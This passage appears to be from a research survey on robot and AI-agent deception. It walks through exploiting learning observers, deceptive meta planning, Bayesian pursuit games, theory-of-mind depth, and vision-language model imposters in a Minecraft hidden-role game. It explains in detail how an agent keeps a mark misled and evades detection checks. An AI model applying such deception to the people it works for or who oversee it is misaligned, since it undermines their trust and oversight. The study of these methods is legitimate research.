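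### What better timing can gain

To keep giving the same observer false beliefs, a robot has to vary its behaviour and also know when the observer will trust it.

The observer in the opening calculation would be easy to exploit in this way. A feint multiplies the odds that the robot always feints by 27, and an honest movement divides them by 27. If the robot alternates the two, the observer's suspicion therefore returns to 5% before every feint. When the robot feints, the observer assigns the decoy a probability of 0.92. When the robot is honest, the observer is still suspicious from the feint before, and assigns 0.42 to the goal the robot is pointing at and 0.58 to the wrong one. Its best guess is wrong in every encounter. This robot feints as often as the one that tosses a coin, so its advantage comes entirely from the order of its movements. The observer can be exploited because it considers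 only a robot that always feints and one that never does.

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) base their definition of deception on this difference. They study opponents that respond to how often a player has taken each action, but not to the order. Their everyday example is the pool shark, who plays badly until the other person is willing to bet. They call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed mixture of actions that the opponent knows, so a player who is known to lie on the toss of a coin is unpredictable but not deceptive. The "deception bonus" is whatever a player can earn beyond what the best such mixture earns.

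One of their examples has the same payoffs as Dragan and colleagues' game, plus a nearly worthless safe option for the opponent. The best mixture the deceiver can announce earns it nothing. But an opponent that always picks the action that would have done best so far loses a point every second round throughout the game. Even a simple learner like this can be hard to exploit in larger games, where the deceiver's best sequence of actions may be computationally intractable to find or even approximate.

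A better learner limits the damage from repeated deception. A learner's regret is how much worse it did than if it had played its best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can earn more per round on average against such a learner than the game's value plus an amount that shrinks towards zero.

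In Dragan and colleagues' game, the learner's total payoff from always trusting over any series of encounters is the negative of its total from always distrusting, so at least one of them is zero or more. The learner's actual total can't fall below the better of the two by more than its regret. The learner therefore loses at most its regret, and the robot can't win more than the learner loses.

*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, against a common family of no-regret learners, a player that knows exactly how the learner updates can collect nearly all of this regret, up to a constant factor. If the learner chooses its learning rate well, the amount collected grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that would be about 20 points over 400 encounters, or fooling the learner 210 times instead of 200.

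A player gains nothing extra from a fixed mixture of actions when all the learner's responses to it are equally good, as trusting and distrusting are against a robot that chooses its actions by coin toss. To gain more, the player has to keep changing its actions as the learner changes. Hedge is one such learning algorithm. *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) shows that the best sequence of actions against it in a two-by-two game repeats in a cycle, except for a few rounds at the end.

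### Adaptation lag

A robot that doesn't know how the observer learns can still react to what the observer did last time. Suppose it meets the observer from the opening calculation and always expects the same response as in the previous encounter. It feints in the first encounter and succeeds. It feints again in the second, but the observer has become suspicious and guesses correctly. The robot then switches to honest movements, which fool the observer twice but also restore its trust, so the next honest movement reveals the goal. This robot fools the observer in two encounters out of three, and fails whenever the observer has just switched between trust and suspicion.

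Cao and colleagues call this delay adaptation lag. The robot adjusts to the observer as it was in the last encounter, but the observer has since learned from that encounter. In the example, the robot loses a fixed share of the encounters because of the lag. Cao and colleagues argue that the lag accumulates when the observer keeps improving, so a robot that only reacts keeps falling further behind.

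They studied the problem with a simulated robot travelling across a grid to one of five possible goals. Each trip has four steps:

1. The robot travels from its start to its real goal.
2. The observer, a small neural network that reads the route as a sequence of coordinates, sees between 40% and 60% of it and gives each goal a probability.
3. The robot receives these probabilities and adjusts its policy, the rule that chooses its moves.
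4. The observer receives the whole route and the real goal, and adjusts its own weights.

Before the first trip, the observer trains on ordinary shortest routes, so it starts out expecting an efficient robot.

The robot's total reward for a trip is

$$R = \sum_t r_t + \big(1 - P(G^*)\big)\,r(G^*),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step, $P(G^*)$ is the probability that the observer gave to the real goal, and $r(G^*)$ is the reward attached to that goal. Moving costs 1 point per step, or $\sqrt{2}$ on a diagonal. If $r(G^*)$ is the 100 points that the environment gives for arriving, the last term is worth 10 points when the observer gives the real goal 0.9, and 80 points when it gives it 0.2.

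Training also includes a term that pushes the observer's probabilities for the goals towards equality, which means 0.2 each with five goals. The robot therefore learns mainly to keep the observer undecided. It would earn a higher reward by making the observer confident in one decoy, but the added term penalises that.

### An outer update

To reduce the lag, Cao and colleagues' method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a second, slower kind of learning. The inner update adjusts the policy after every trip. The outer update, after every $M$ trips, adjusts the policy from which the inner updates start:

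$$\theta_0 \leftarrow \theta_0 - \beta\,\nabla_{\theta_0} L\big(\theta_M(\theta_0)\big).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting policy, $\theta_M$ is the policy after $M$ inner updates, $L$ is a loss that falls as the robot does better, and $\beta$ is the step size. The main experiments used $M = 2$. The aim is a starting policy that performs well after it has adapted, rather than immediately.

Cao and colleagues' argument that this anticipates the observer is clearest for a single trip. Let $\phi_1$ be the observer's weights after it has learned from that trip. A small change in the starting policy then affects the later loss in two ways:

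$$\frac{dL(\theta_1, \phi_1)}{d\theta_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}\frac{\partial \theta_1}{\partial \theta_0} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_1}\frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial \theta_0}.$$

The first product covers the robot's own adaptation, and the second covers the observer's. A different policy produces a different route, which changes what the observer learns and therefore how well the robot does next time. A robot that used the second product would choose today's route partly to influence what the observer learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) had already applied the same idea to games between learning agents, with each agent optimising its return against the opponent as the opponent would be after one more learning step.

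The method that Cao and colleagues tested uses an update rule that contains only the first product. To calculate the second, the robot would need to know the observer's weights and how they change, but it receives only the observer's predictions. To save computation, the implementation also leaves out the second-order terms that describe how the adapted policy depends on the starting one. The remaining update moves the starting policy slightly in the direction that would have improved the adapted policy. The experiments can therefore show that the outer update helps, but not that it helps by predicting what the observer will learn.

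### Four hundred trips

Each run lasted 400 trips, and Cao and colleagues repeated every run 100 times with different random seeds. They report results for grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells with large obstacles, although one passage in their appendix mentions only the smaller size. They compared their method with four others:

- an honest robot, which heads directly for its goal;
- Liu and colleagues' ambiguity method;
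- a version of it that learns without a model of its surroundings, from Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*;
- a "naive" robot, which makes the inner update after each trip but not the outer one.

On both grids, the robot with the outer update kept the observer's probability for the real goal lowest throughout the 400 trips. The other methods got steadily worse. Liu and colleagues' method did fairly well at first, because the observer had trained only on efficient routes, but its robot kept taking much the same route and the observer learned it. By the last trip, the observer could identify the real goals of all the other robots early in the journey. To stay deceptive, the robot with the outer update took slightly longer routes.

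The comparison with the naive robot is the most informative because the full method differs from it only in the outer update. With $M = 1$, the full method did about as well as the naive robot and also declined over time. Intermediate values of $M$ worked best, and very large values did slightly worse because the outer updates were too rare. This is good evidence that learning across several trips matters.

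The outer update may matter simply because it keeps the robot's routes varied. When Cao and colleagues mapped the routes by similarity, the naive robot's routes formed a tight cluster, while the routes of the robot with the outer update spread into new clusters over successive trips. None of the four comparison methods was designed to vary its routes. A robot with a rule like Ayub and colleagues', which avoids whatever it has done most often, would have been a useful fifth comparison. If it had done equally well, the outer update would be a more complicated method than necessary for making the robot unpredictable.

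Some details of the set-up are unclear, which makes the results harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues write in one place that the robot begins by imitating 10,000 routes from Liu and colleagues' method, and in another that it and the naive robot both begin honest. They also don't make clear whether the real goal changes from trip to trip within a run. If it stays the same, the observer can improve just by remembering where the robot went before, without learning anything about its routes.

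### Pirates

Making the observer think the real goal is unlikely helps the robot only if the observer then does the wrong thing. Cao and colleagues tested this with pirates, who try to intercept the robot on a grid with many scattered obstacles. The pirates always take the shortest path to the goal that the observer considers most likely, and move at the same speed as the robot. The researchers took robots and observers that had met 50, 200 or 400 times, stopped both from learning further, and ran 100 trials for each combination.

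Capture rates rose for every method as the number of earlier encounters increased. The robot with the outer update had the lowest rate at every stage, and its rate rose much more slowly than those of the naive robot and Liu and colleagues' method. The observer was still getting better at capturing it after 400 encounters, so "sustained" deception here means deception that becomes less effective more slowly.

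The protocol gives both sides information they might not have in practice. After each trip, the observer learns the real goal, which is reasonable if it can watch the robot arrive, but less so if the robot disappears into a building with several exits. The robot learns exactly what probability the observer gave to each goal. An enemy planning an ambush would not normally share this, although the robot might infer the enemy's best guess from the location of the ambush. Without the observer's probabilities, the robot couldn't make even the inner update.

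The observer is also a fairly weak learner. It makes one adjustment after each trip, based on that trip alone. It learns which routes lead to which goals, but never considers that the robot may be choosing its routes to mislead it. The experiments were all grid simulations, with no people or physical robots, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a human observer, who might notice a change of habit after one or two trips.

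## Misleading a pursuer who expects deception

In *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang and Zhu (2019) study a pursuer that knows from the start that its target is hiding something and revises its belief at every step of a single chase. This pursuer is harder to deceive than the observer that guided the pirates, which learned only between trips and never suspected a trick. The deceiver has to keep the pursuer misled, or at least unsure, until it is too late for the pursuer to act.

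### Two drones and two harbours

The game is a simulated chase between two drones over 40 stages. The evader's goal is to finish at one of two harbours, Normandy or Calais, and transmit intelligence from there. The pursuer's goal is to finish close to the evader and interfere with the signal. Each drone sees both positions at every stage, and random disturbances push both slightly off course.

Each drone also has a private type, a fact about itself that the other doesn't know. The evader's type is the harbour it wants to reach, and the pursuer's type is its manoeuvrability, high or low. The list of possible types is common knowledge, which means both drones know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

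In the case study the evader's real target is Calais. Let $b_k$ be the probability that the pursuer gives to Calais at stage $k$. After seeing the evader's next position, the pursuer applies Bayes' rule:

$$b_{k+1} = \frac{b_k\,a_k}{b_k\,a_k + (1-b_k)\,c_k}.$$

Here $a_k$ is the likelihood of the new position if the evader wants Calais, and $c_k$ is its likelihood if the evader wants Normandy. The robot arm's observer compared each movement with the efficient path to each bottle, but this pursuer knows the evader's costs, so it compares each movement with how a deceptive evader would move if it were heading for each harbour. A detour towards Normandy is no evidence for Normandy if an evader bound for Calais would make the same detour.

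Repeating the update gives

$$b_k = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{b_0} - 1\right)\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{c_j}{a_j}}.$$

Only the product of the ratios matters, so the order of the observations makes no difference. A planted belief fades quickly once the evader's movements start to reveal its goal. Suppose false intelligence has led the pursuer to start with a probability of only 0.1 for Calais, and each new position is twice as likely if the evader wants Calais as if it doesn't. The pursuer's probability for Calais rises to 0.64 after four observations and 0.97 after eight. Starting from 0.01 instead would delay the pursuer by only three or four observations.

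### Planning with beliefs frozen

A drone that plans ahead has to assume something about what both sides will believe later. The most demanding approach accounts for every future change in those beliefs. In the simplest, the drone plans all the remaining stages as if neither side's beliefs will change, makes the first move, updates its belief, and plans again. Huang and Zhu also allow for drones that anticipate the next few updates and treat beliefs as fixed after that.

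The choice can change what a deceiver does. Suppose the evader can fly straight towards its harbour for a penalty of 1, or towards the midpoint between the harbours for a penalty of 2. The pursuer gives the real harbour a probability of 0.5. Flying straight would raise this to 0.8, while flying towards the midpoint would leave it unchanged. Interference will later add a penalty of ten times the probability the pursuer gives to the real harbour.

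| Move | Total cost with beliefs frozen | Total cost with the update included |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Midpoint | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

If the evader plans as though the pursuer's beliefs will not change, it flies straight and gives itself away. It can react to what the pursuer believes now, but it has no reason to influence what the pursuer will believe next.

Huang and Zhu used frozen beliefs for their numerical results because the full calculation is hard without further simplification. Their evader is still deceptive because they built ambiguity into its cost function. At every stage except the last, the function penalizes distance from both harbours nearly equally, so the evader starts out towards the midpoint between them. At the last stage, the function penalizes only distance from the evader's real target.

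In one version, the evader's objective doesn't depend on the pursuer, and Huang and Zhu prove that nothing the pursuer does or believes affects the evader's strategy. This evader hides its target for many stages without using a model of the pursuer. In the other version, the evader also tries to keep its distance from the pursuer, so it needs the pursuer's current belief to predict where the pursuer will fly.

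### How long the secret lasts

Huang and Zhu measure the deception by the stage of truth revelation, the first stage after which the probability the mark assigns to the true type stays above a threshold, such as 0.95, until the end. A brief rise above the threshold doesn't count, because random disturbances can cause one. They call a mark deceivable up to a given stage if revelation is unlikely before then, whatever the mark believed at the start.

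The last condition is too strict if taken literally. A pursuer that started 99% sure of Calais and learned nothing would count as having found out the truth immediately, so it would not be deceivable. Huang and Zhu avoid this problem in their own test by starting both drones at 50%.

In that test, deceivability depended on how different the possible types were. The pursuer can more easily distinguish harbours that are further apart. The evader had to distinguish two levels of manoeuvrability, which the model represents as numbers that scale the pursuer's response to its controls. When one level was 0.3 and the other was anywhere between 0.26 and 0.36, the evader could not learn within 40 stages which pursuer it faced.

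Hiding the target also takes effort. The evader whose objective did not include the pursuer turned towards its real harbour about halfway through, because turning later would have taken much more effort. Giving ambiguity more weight kept the target hidden for longer, but left the evader farther from it at the end. The pursuer's belief fluctuated during the ambiguous part of the flight, then moved quickly towards the truth. Even with a badly wrong initial belief, the pursuer finished close to the evader.

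The pursuer did not have to be certain before it acted. Huang and Zhu compared their strategy with two simpler ones. One copied the evader's path a stage behind, and the other waited in place until the truth came out, then flew to where it expected the evader to finish. Both brought the pursuer close to the evader, but at a much higher total cost. The total cost of waiting rose with the delay, and exceeded that of copying when the truth came out after stage 34. An evader that merely keeps its pursuer undecided therefore gains less than it might seem, because the pursuer can still take a sensible course.

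### When a disguise backfires

The evader can also try to mislead the pursuer before the chase by planting false intelligence about its destination. A more mistaken initial belief lowered the evader's costs when the pursuer never updated that belief, but raised them slightly when it did. When the pursuer began with a probability above 0.65 for the real target, both drones had lower costs if the pursuer learned during the chase than if it didn't.

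The pursuer can also hide its own type. A slow pursuer that passed for an agile one learned the evader's target sooner and with less wavering, because the evader reacted to the pursuer it thought it faced. An agile pursuer gained nothing by passing for a slow one. The disguise also didn't help against an evader whose objective did not depend on the pursuer, because its beliefs about the pursuer did not affect its path. A false belief helps a deceiver only if it changes the other agent's actions in the deceiver's favor.

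To judge whether secrecy pays overall, Huang and Zhu define the price of deception:

$$p_d = \frac{\eta_1\hat{V}_1 + \eta_2\hat{V}_2 + \eta_0}{\eta_1\bar{V}_1 + \eta_2\bar{V}_2 + \eta_0}.$$

$\hat{V}_1$ and $\hat{V}_2$ are the drones' expected costs when both types are public, and $\bar{V}_1$ and $\bar{V}_2$ are their costs when the types are private. The weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ add up to 1, and $\eta_0$ is a positive constant. A higher price is better, despite the name, because a value above 1 means that secrecy lowered the total cost.

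Suppose the evader's cost is 60 and the pursuer's is 40 when their types are public, and that these costs become 40 and 50 when their types are private. With equal weights and a negligible $\eta_0$, the price is $50/45 \approx 1.11$, even though the pursuer is worse off. In the simulations, the price could exceed 1 and changed little with the pursuer's initial belief or manoeuvrability. The price is useful to someone who owns both robots, but it doesn't show whether a deceiver gained at its target's expense.

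### Why a longer deception needs a richer model

A robot that sends only one signal needs just a list of possible signals and the response it expects to each. Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot worked this way. In an interaction with many steps, the pursuer's response to a signal also depends on what the pursuer already believes.

Suppose a feint doubles the odds the pursuer gives the decoy, and the pursuer changes course only when its probability for the decoy passes 0.5. If the probability starts at 0.4, one feint raises it to 0.57 and works. If it starts at 0.1, the same feint raises it to 0.18 and wastes fuel. If it is already 0.9, the feint is unnecessary. The robot's position is the same in all three cases, so a planner that tracks only positions can't distinguish them.

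Huang and Zhu's full method deals with this by adding every player's belief to the state, the set of facts from which the planner predicts what happens next. The state becomes

$$y^k = (x^k, \beta_1^k, \dots, \beta_N^k),$$

where $x^k$ holds the physical positions and $\beta_i^k$ is player $i$'s belief. A planner can then treat a change of belief like a change of position, as something its moves bring about.

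To deceive a mark that learns its habits, a robot must know what the mark believes now and also predict how the mark will interpret the next signal. It therefore has to represent the mark's learning rule, or at least how fast the mark learns. A suspicious mark also has beliefs about the robot. In the repeated-feint calculation, the same movements convinced a trusting observer but not a wary one.

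*Deceptive Labeling* (2020) gives a strict version of this requirement for games in which one player misperceives the situation. The mark discovers its mistake as soon as the deceiver makes a move that would be irrational in the game the mark thinks it is playing. To stay undetected, the deceiver has to choose moves that are rational in the mark's version until it has secured a win in the real game. It therefore has to keep track of both games when planning.

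To see how the state grows, suppose the robot has 100 possible positions and two possible goals. If the planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, each probability can take 11 values from 0 to 1.

| What the planner tracks | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The robot's position | 100 |
| Also the mark's belief about the goal (11 values) | 1,100 |
| Also how fast the mark learns (slow, medium or fast) | 3,300 |
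| Also the mark's belief that the robot is deceptive (11 values) | 36,300 |

This is manageable, and much smaller than a record of everything the mark has seen. With four possible moves per step, there are more than a million different histories after ten steps. If the mark follows Bayes' rule with two hypotheses, one number can replace the whole history, since the order of the evidence doesn't matter. Five possible goals require four numbers, which gives 1,001 possible beliefs at the same precision.

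Sometimes the planner needs to track only the robot's position, because that already determines what the observer believes, as it does for the robot arm's observer and Masters and Sardina's route-watcher. A summary of the mark's belief is enough whenever two histories with the same summary would lead the mark to respond in the same way from then on. A summary of the overall evidence fails for people like those who judged the disc by its last movement, because they may respond differently to two paths with the same overall evidence.

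The robot must also be able to work out the summary, which requires knowing what the mark saw, what it believed at the start and how it updates its beliefs. An approximation may be enough. The agents in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* assume that the other players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the researchers found this assumption effective even though the other players don't explicitly do so.

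A robot does not necessarily need a model of the mark's belief throughout a long deception. If the mark's reactions were perfectly predictable, a planner could use such a model to work out the whole sequence of moves in advance, and a robot without one could carry it out. Disturbances make this harder because the mark's belief may come to differ from what the plan predicted, and the robot then needs some way to notice and adjust.

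### How many levels of belief are useful

The count so far applies only if the robot knows exactly what the mark believes. If it doesn't, it needs a probability for each of the 11 values that the mark's belief might take. If those probabilities are multiples of one tenth, the robot's belief about the mark's belief can take 184,756 forms. If the mark is also unsure what the robot thinks, and assigns probabilities to those 184,756 possibilities in the same way, its belief can take about $10^{46}$ forms.

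*ℵ-IPOMDP* writes this nesting as a formula. For an agent that reasons at level $k$, the state is

$$is_k = \langle s,\ \theta_{k-1}\rangle, \qquad \theta_{k-1} = \langle \psi,\ b_{k-1}(is_{k-1})\rangle.$$

Here $s$ is the physical state, and $\theta_{k-1}$ describes the other agent by its fixed traits $\psi$, such as what it wants, and its belief $b_{k-1}$ about a state of the same kind one level down. An agent that reasons level by level has to stop at some level. Huang and Zhu didn't have to choose one because they assumed common knowledge and looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best responses to one another.

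Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated the effect of each extra level. A buyer enters a maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. A seller watches the buyer walk to one fruit and eat it, then sets a price for each fruit. The buyer then chooses again, this time paying the price. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances but not the buyer's values.

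Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. For simplicity, suppose also that agents always choose what seems best to them, although the buyers in the simulation sometimes chose the worse option. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9 for it. The buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

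A buyer that anticipates this inference takes the apple instead and loses 0.5. A trusting seller then concludes that the apple is worth at least 1 to the buyer, wrongly ruling out the buyer's true valuation, and does best by charging 5 for each fruit. The buyer gets its orange for 5 and gains 4.5, for a total of 4. It has given up 1 point in the first stage to gain 4 more in the last.

In this simplified version, the buyer should take the nearer fruit if it is less than about 1.7 steps away, regardless of which fruit it prefers. The simulated buyers did so up to about 2 steps.

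The buyer deceives because it can predict what the seller will infer and their interests conflict. Its objective includes only fruit, distance and price, with no reward for hiding its preferences. Huang and Zhu's evader, by contrast, incurred a penalty for being unambiguous.

| Agent | Whom it expects to face | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Level −1 buyer | Nobody | Takes what it likes best at each stage |
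| Level 0 seller | An honest buyer | Infers preferences from the walk and prices accordingly |
| Level 1 buyer | A trusting seller | Accepts a loss to mislead the seller |
| Level 2 seller | A misleading buyer | Discounts or ignores cheap signals |
| Level 3 buyer | A sceptical seller | Finds little room for further tricks |

The level 2 seller knows that a misleading (level 1) buyer would take a very close apple whichever fruit it preferred, so it learns nothing from that choice and prices the two fruits equally. It treats a long walk as stronger evidence of preference than a trusting seller would, because a misleading buyer goes to the far fruit only if it strongly prefers it. For example, when the apple is seven steps away, a misleading buyer favours it only if it is worth about 7.5 or more, whereas an honest buyer favours it from 7.

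A sceptical seller avoids forming a false belief but still doesn't learn what the buyer wants, because the buyer's signal no longer carries information, as with the robot that lied half the time. The level 3 buyer then attempts only small tricks, when the two fruits are about equally far away. Otherwise it behaves much like the level 1 buyer, because the sceptical seller would charge a high price for any clear sign of a preference.

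In this game, a deceiver gets nearly all the benefit from the first step, modelling what the seller will infer. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation, because an agent at level $k$ has to solve about $|M|^k$ planning problems, where $|M|$ is the number of models it considers for the other agent. With five models, that means 5 problems at level 1 and 125 at level 3.

Deeper reasoning can also do harm. Each of these agents assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it, so a level 2 seller that meets an honest buyer will distrust good evidence. *How much does it help to know* describes agents that don't make this assumption. Each extra level gives them another hypothesis about what the opponent will do, and they compare all the hypotheses with what it actually does. A robot built this way could reason deeply about a wary target and still treat a naive one as naive.

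In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Sarkadi simulated the same contest in whole societies, where some agents deceived and others investigated deception, at different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle of dominance. Higher levels of theory of mind also affected deceivers differently from investigators. Population size and learning from others influenced which strategies dominated.

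Sarkadi's societies and the buyer-seller game are both simulations of software agents, not robots. In both, the useful depth of reasoning depends on the opponent. A target that reasons one level further can make a successful deceiver fail, so no single depth is enough against every opponent.

However, an arms race need not keep raising agents' cognitive levels. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models populations in which agents can make those at lower cognitive levels believe anything. Even so, in almost all games, any stable population consists entirely of agents at the lowest level, all playing the same efficient action. A plausible reason is that agents gain little by deceiving others who already do what is best for everyone. A pursuer and an evader don't share a common interest in this way, so the result applies less to them than to traders who meet repeatedly.

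### When a fixed trick is enough

A robot with no model of its target can also keep deceiving it for a long time if the target learns slowly or can't check the outcome. In Huang and Zhu's work, a pursuer that never updated its belief remained misled by false intelligence through all 40 stages. The repeated feint would likewise keep working on an observer that never saw where the robot ended up.

Even a target that updates its beliefs perfectly can stay fooled if the truth isn't among its hypotheses. *ℵ-IPOMDP* shows this in a 12-round game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver assumes the sender is one of two kinds. Greedy senders start near zero and raise their offers after a refusal, so the receiver earns more by refusing at first. Random senders offer any amount with equal probability,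 so refusing doesn't raise later offers and the receiver should accept every offer.

The deceiver opens with a fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the deceiver then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so a run of low offers can't rule out a random sender. The receiver held the false belief for the whole game, and the deceiver kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

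The paper concludes that this kind of deception requires theory of mind, but the conclusion depends on the paper's axioms, one of which requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim. The deceiver in the simulation found the trick by modeling the receiver. Once the trick is known, however, a robot could give the same receiver the same false belief by following the script "offer a lot once, then offer little".

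A fixed disguise can survive in a population even when some of its targets see through it. In *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014), defectors give up some of their payoff to pass as cooperators, and wary cooperators recognise them only some of the time. Neither side reasons about beliefs. Deceivers sometimes did better when they had to give up more for the disguise, and better detection did not always favour cooperation, because the strategies beat one another in a cycle and formed shifting patterns across the population.

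The script in the 12-round game stops working if the receiver can notice that something is wrong, even without knowing what. *ℵ-IPOMDP* gives the receiver two checks. The receiver compares its total income with what each known kind of sender would have provided. It also compresses the sequence of offers with an ordinary file-compression program and compares the result with those for 200 simulated sequences from each kind. A long run of similar low offers usually compresses much more than random offers do. If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer, at a cost to both sides.

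A deceiver that could simulate the checks adapted by varying its offers to look properly random and keeping the receiver's income within the expected range, which reduced the gap between their incomes. A deceiver that would accept only a large share for itself mostly stopped playing. The scripted robot could do neither, and would lose its income when it failed the checks.

At strict settings, the checks led the receiver to mistake genuinely random senders for deceivers, and it earned less than it would have without any protection. Some settings also cut its income from the deceiver by more than half, because the deceiver made honest-looking offers only while they were profitable, then let the receiver end the game.

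## Vision-language agents with hidden roles in a simulated world

The earlier deceivers that predicted a mark's beliefs used formulas or rules chosen by their designers. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can instead describe in ordinary words what other players seem to believe. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had such models control characters in Minecraft, a video game set in a 3D world of blocks, and play a version of Among Us, a game of hidden roles. They varied the parts of the agent one at a time, including a written record of beliefs, and counted how often the deceivers won.

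### The game and the agent

Two of the eight players are imposters, who know each other's roles. The other six are crewmates, who don't know who the imposters are. In the task phase, players move around a map of rooms and corridors and can't talk. Each crewmate has three missions, which involve standing at a station for a fixed time. Imposters try to kill crewmates unseen and must wait three minutes between kills.

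The meeting phase begins when someone reports a body or presses an emergency button. The game moves all living players to a central room, where each can speak up to three times before they vote. The player with the most votes is eliminated unless there is a tie.

Crewmates win by finishing all their missions, which dead players can continue as ghosts, or by voting out both imposters. Imposters win when the living crewmates no longer outnumber them, or when the match reaches 200 steps. To win the first way, two surviving imposters have to get rid of four crewmates.

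At each step, an agent receives an image from its body's viewpoint, its own position, some status signals and the chat so far. It chooses an activity, such as moving, killing, reporting a dead body or working on a mission, and other software turns the choice into a short program that walks the agent's body to a place or makes it strike. Unlike the planner for the deceptive arm, the model never controls individual limbs.

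The agent has five exchangeable parts:

| Part | One setting | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Players currently in view | A map of players, with their last known positions |
| Memory | A buffer of recent steps | A written record of beliefs about each player |
| Planning | A fresh choice at every step | A strategy, renewed every five steps, that guides each choice |
| Reflection | None | A review after each meeting, which revises suspicions and stores lessons |
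| Prompt | Rules and role only | Also deception tactics, with examples |

### An imposter that can't keep track of its victim

The game broke down when the imposters could not perceive enough of the world. In 10 matches, five with GPT-4.1-mini and five with Qwen3.6-27B, imposters with only first-person vision killed nobody. With the map, the same models averaged 3.0 and 3.4 kills per match, respectively, and each won two of five matches. Without it, GPT-4.1-mini won none and Qwen won one, when time ran out.

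The planner could target a victim only while the victim was in view. Killing fell from 19.8% to 0.8% of Qwen's plans. Even when an imposter started an attack, its target often disappeared round a corner, and the imposter had no memory of the target's position to follow. GPT-4.1-mini's five matches had no bodies and no meetings, so its imposters never had an occasion to lie aloud.

The map showed the positions of players up to about 96 blocks away, including those behind walls or behind the agent's back. Ahn and colleagues gave it to both sides in all later matches. Vision was still necessary, as GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 0.2 kills per match with the map but no images. Limiting the map to 36 blocks resulted in 2.0 kills per match and no wins. Each variation had only five matches, so the exact figures mean little, but the differences in kills are large.

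Earlier deceivers had most of this information from the start. Huang and Zhu's drones saw each other's position at every stage, and the robot arm assumed that its observer was watching the whole movement. An imposter has to find its victim, remember where the others are and judge who can see it. If it gets any of these wrong, a good theory of what the others believe won't be enough to deceive them.

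But the collapse was mainly in killing. An imposter with first-person vision could still walk to a mission station and pretend to work, but it couldn't reach the situations in which pretending would help it win. The experiment therefore shows that this game requires better spatial perception than the models had, not that an agent needs a map to deceive.

### A record of beliefs against a plain buffer

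The written record holds a suspicion score between 0 and 1 for every player, with short notes. In a separate call at each step, the language model reads the latest events and can raise or lower a score by up to 0.3, with a reason.

A crewmate's scores estimate who the imposters are, which an imposter already knows. Ahn and colleagues say that an imposter's scores track who suspects it or its teammate, which would make them second-order beliefs. However, the instructions for the two roles differ only in the name of the role, so the model has to infer this change of meaning.

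Agents without the record still have some beliefs, because both kinds of agent keep a simpler suspicion score, which rises by 0.15 for any player the agent accuses in a meeting. The record replaces the buffer of recent steps, so agents with the record lose some detail about what just happened.

The main experiment covered all 16 combinations of the imposter's memory, planning, reflection and prompt. Each combination played three matches against each of two kinds of crewmate, with each of the two models playing both sides, for 192 matches in all. The table gives imposter wins, added up from the results for each combination.

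| Imposter's setting | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-4.1-mini | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer of recent steps | 25 of 48 | 22 of 48 | 47 of 96 (49%) |
| Record of beliefs | 21 of 48 | 19 of 48 | 40 of 96 (42%) |
| Long-term planning | 25 of 48 | 23 of 48 | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Step-by-step choice | 21 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 39 of 96 (41%) |

The plain buffer did slightly better than the record of beliefs, and long-term planning did slightly better than choosing step by step. Neither difference is reliable. For memory, the standard error of the difference is

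$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{96} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{96}} \approx 0.07,$$

so a 95% interval runs from about 7 points in favour of the record to 21 points in favour of the buffer. For planning, it runs from about 5 points in favour of step-by-step choice to 23 in favour of long-term planning. The researchers had predicted both directions and set a lenient threshold of 0.10 for a one-sided test. Planning just passed ($p = 0.096$) and memory didn't ($p = 0.155$).

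The gap between the two kinds of memory came entirely from imposters that didn't reflect after meetings, which won 23 matches with the buffer and 16 with the record. Imposters that did reflect won 24 of 48 matches with each. Perhaps reviewing a meeting made up for the detail that the record left out. But a difference of seven matches could easily be luck, and nobody had predicted this pattern.

Ahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models, using 96 matches for each. The buffer again won more often, by 35% to 29% with Gemini-3-flash and by 65% to 46% with Gemma4-31B. Long-term planning was ahead by only one match with each model. Across all four models, the buffer won 95 matches out of 192 and the record 76, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 20.

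That evidence against the belief record looks weaker when compared with the study's larger experiment, a tournament in which each of 12 models played imposter against every model, including itself. The tournament used four pairings of imposter and crewmate settings, with 288 matches for each pairing, and reflection was on throughout.

| Crewmates' settings | Imposters' settings | Imposter wins |
|---|---|---|
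| Record, step by step | Record, step by step | 59.0% |
| Record, step by step | Buffer, long-term planning | 47.2% |
| Buffer, long-term planning | Buffer, long-term planning | 51.7% |
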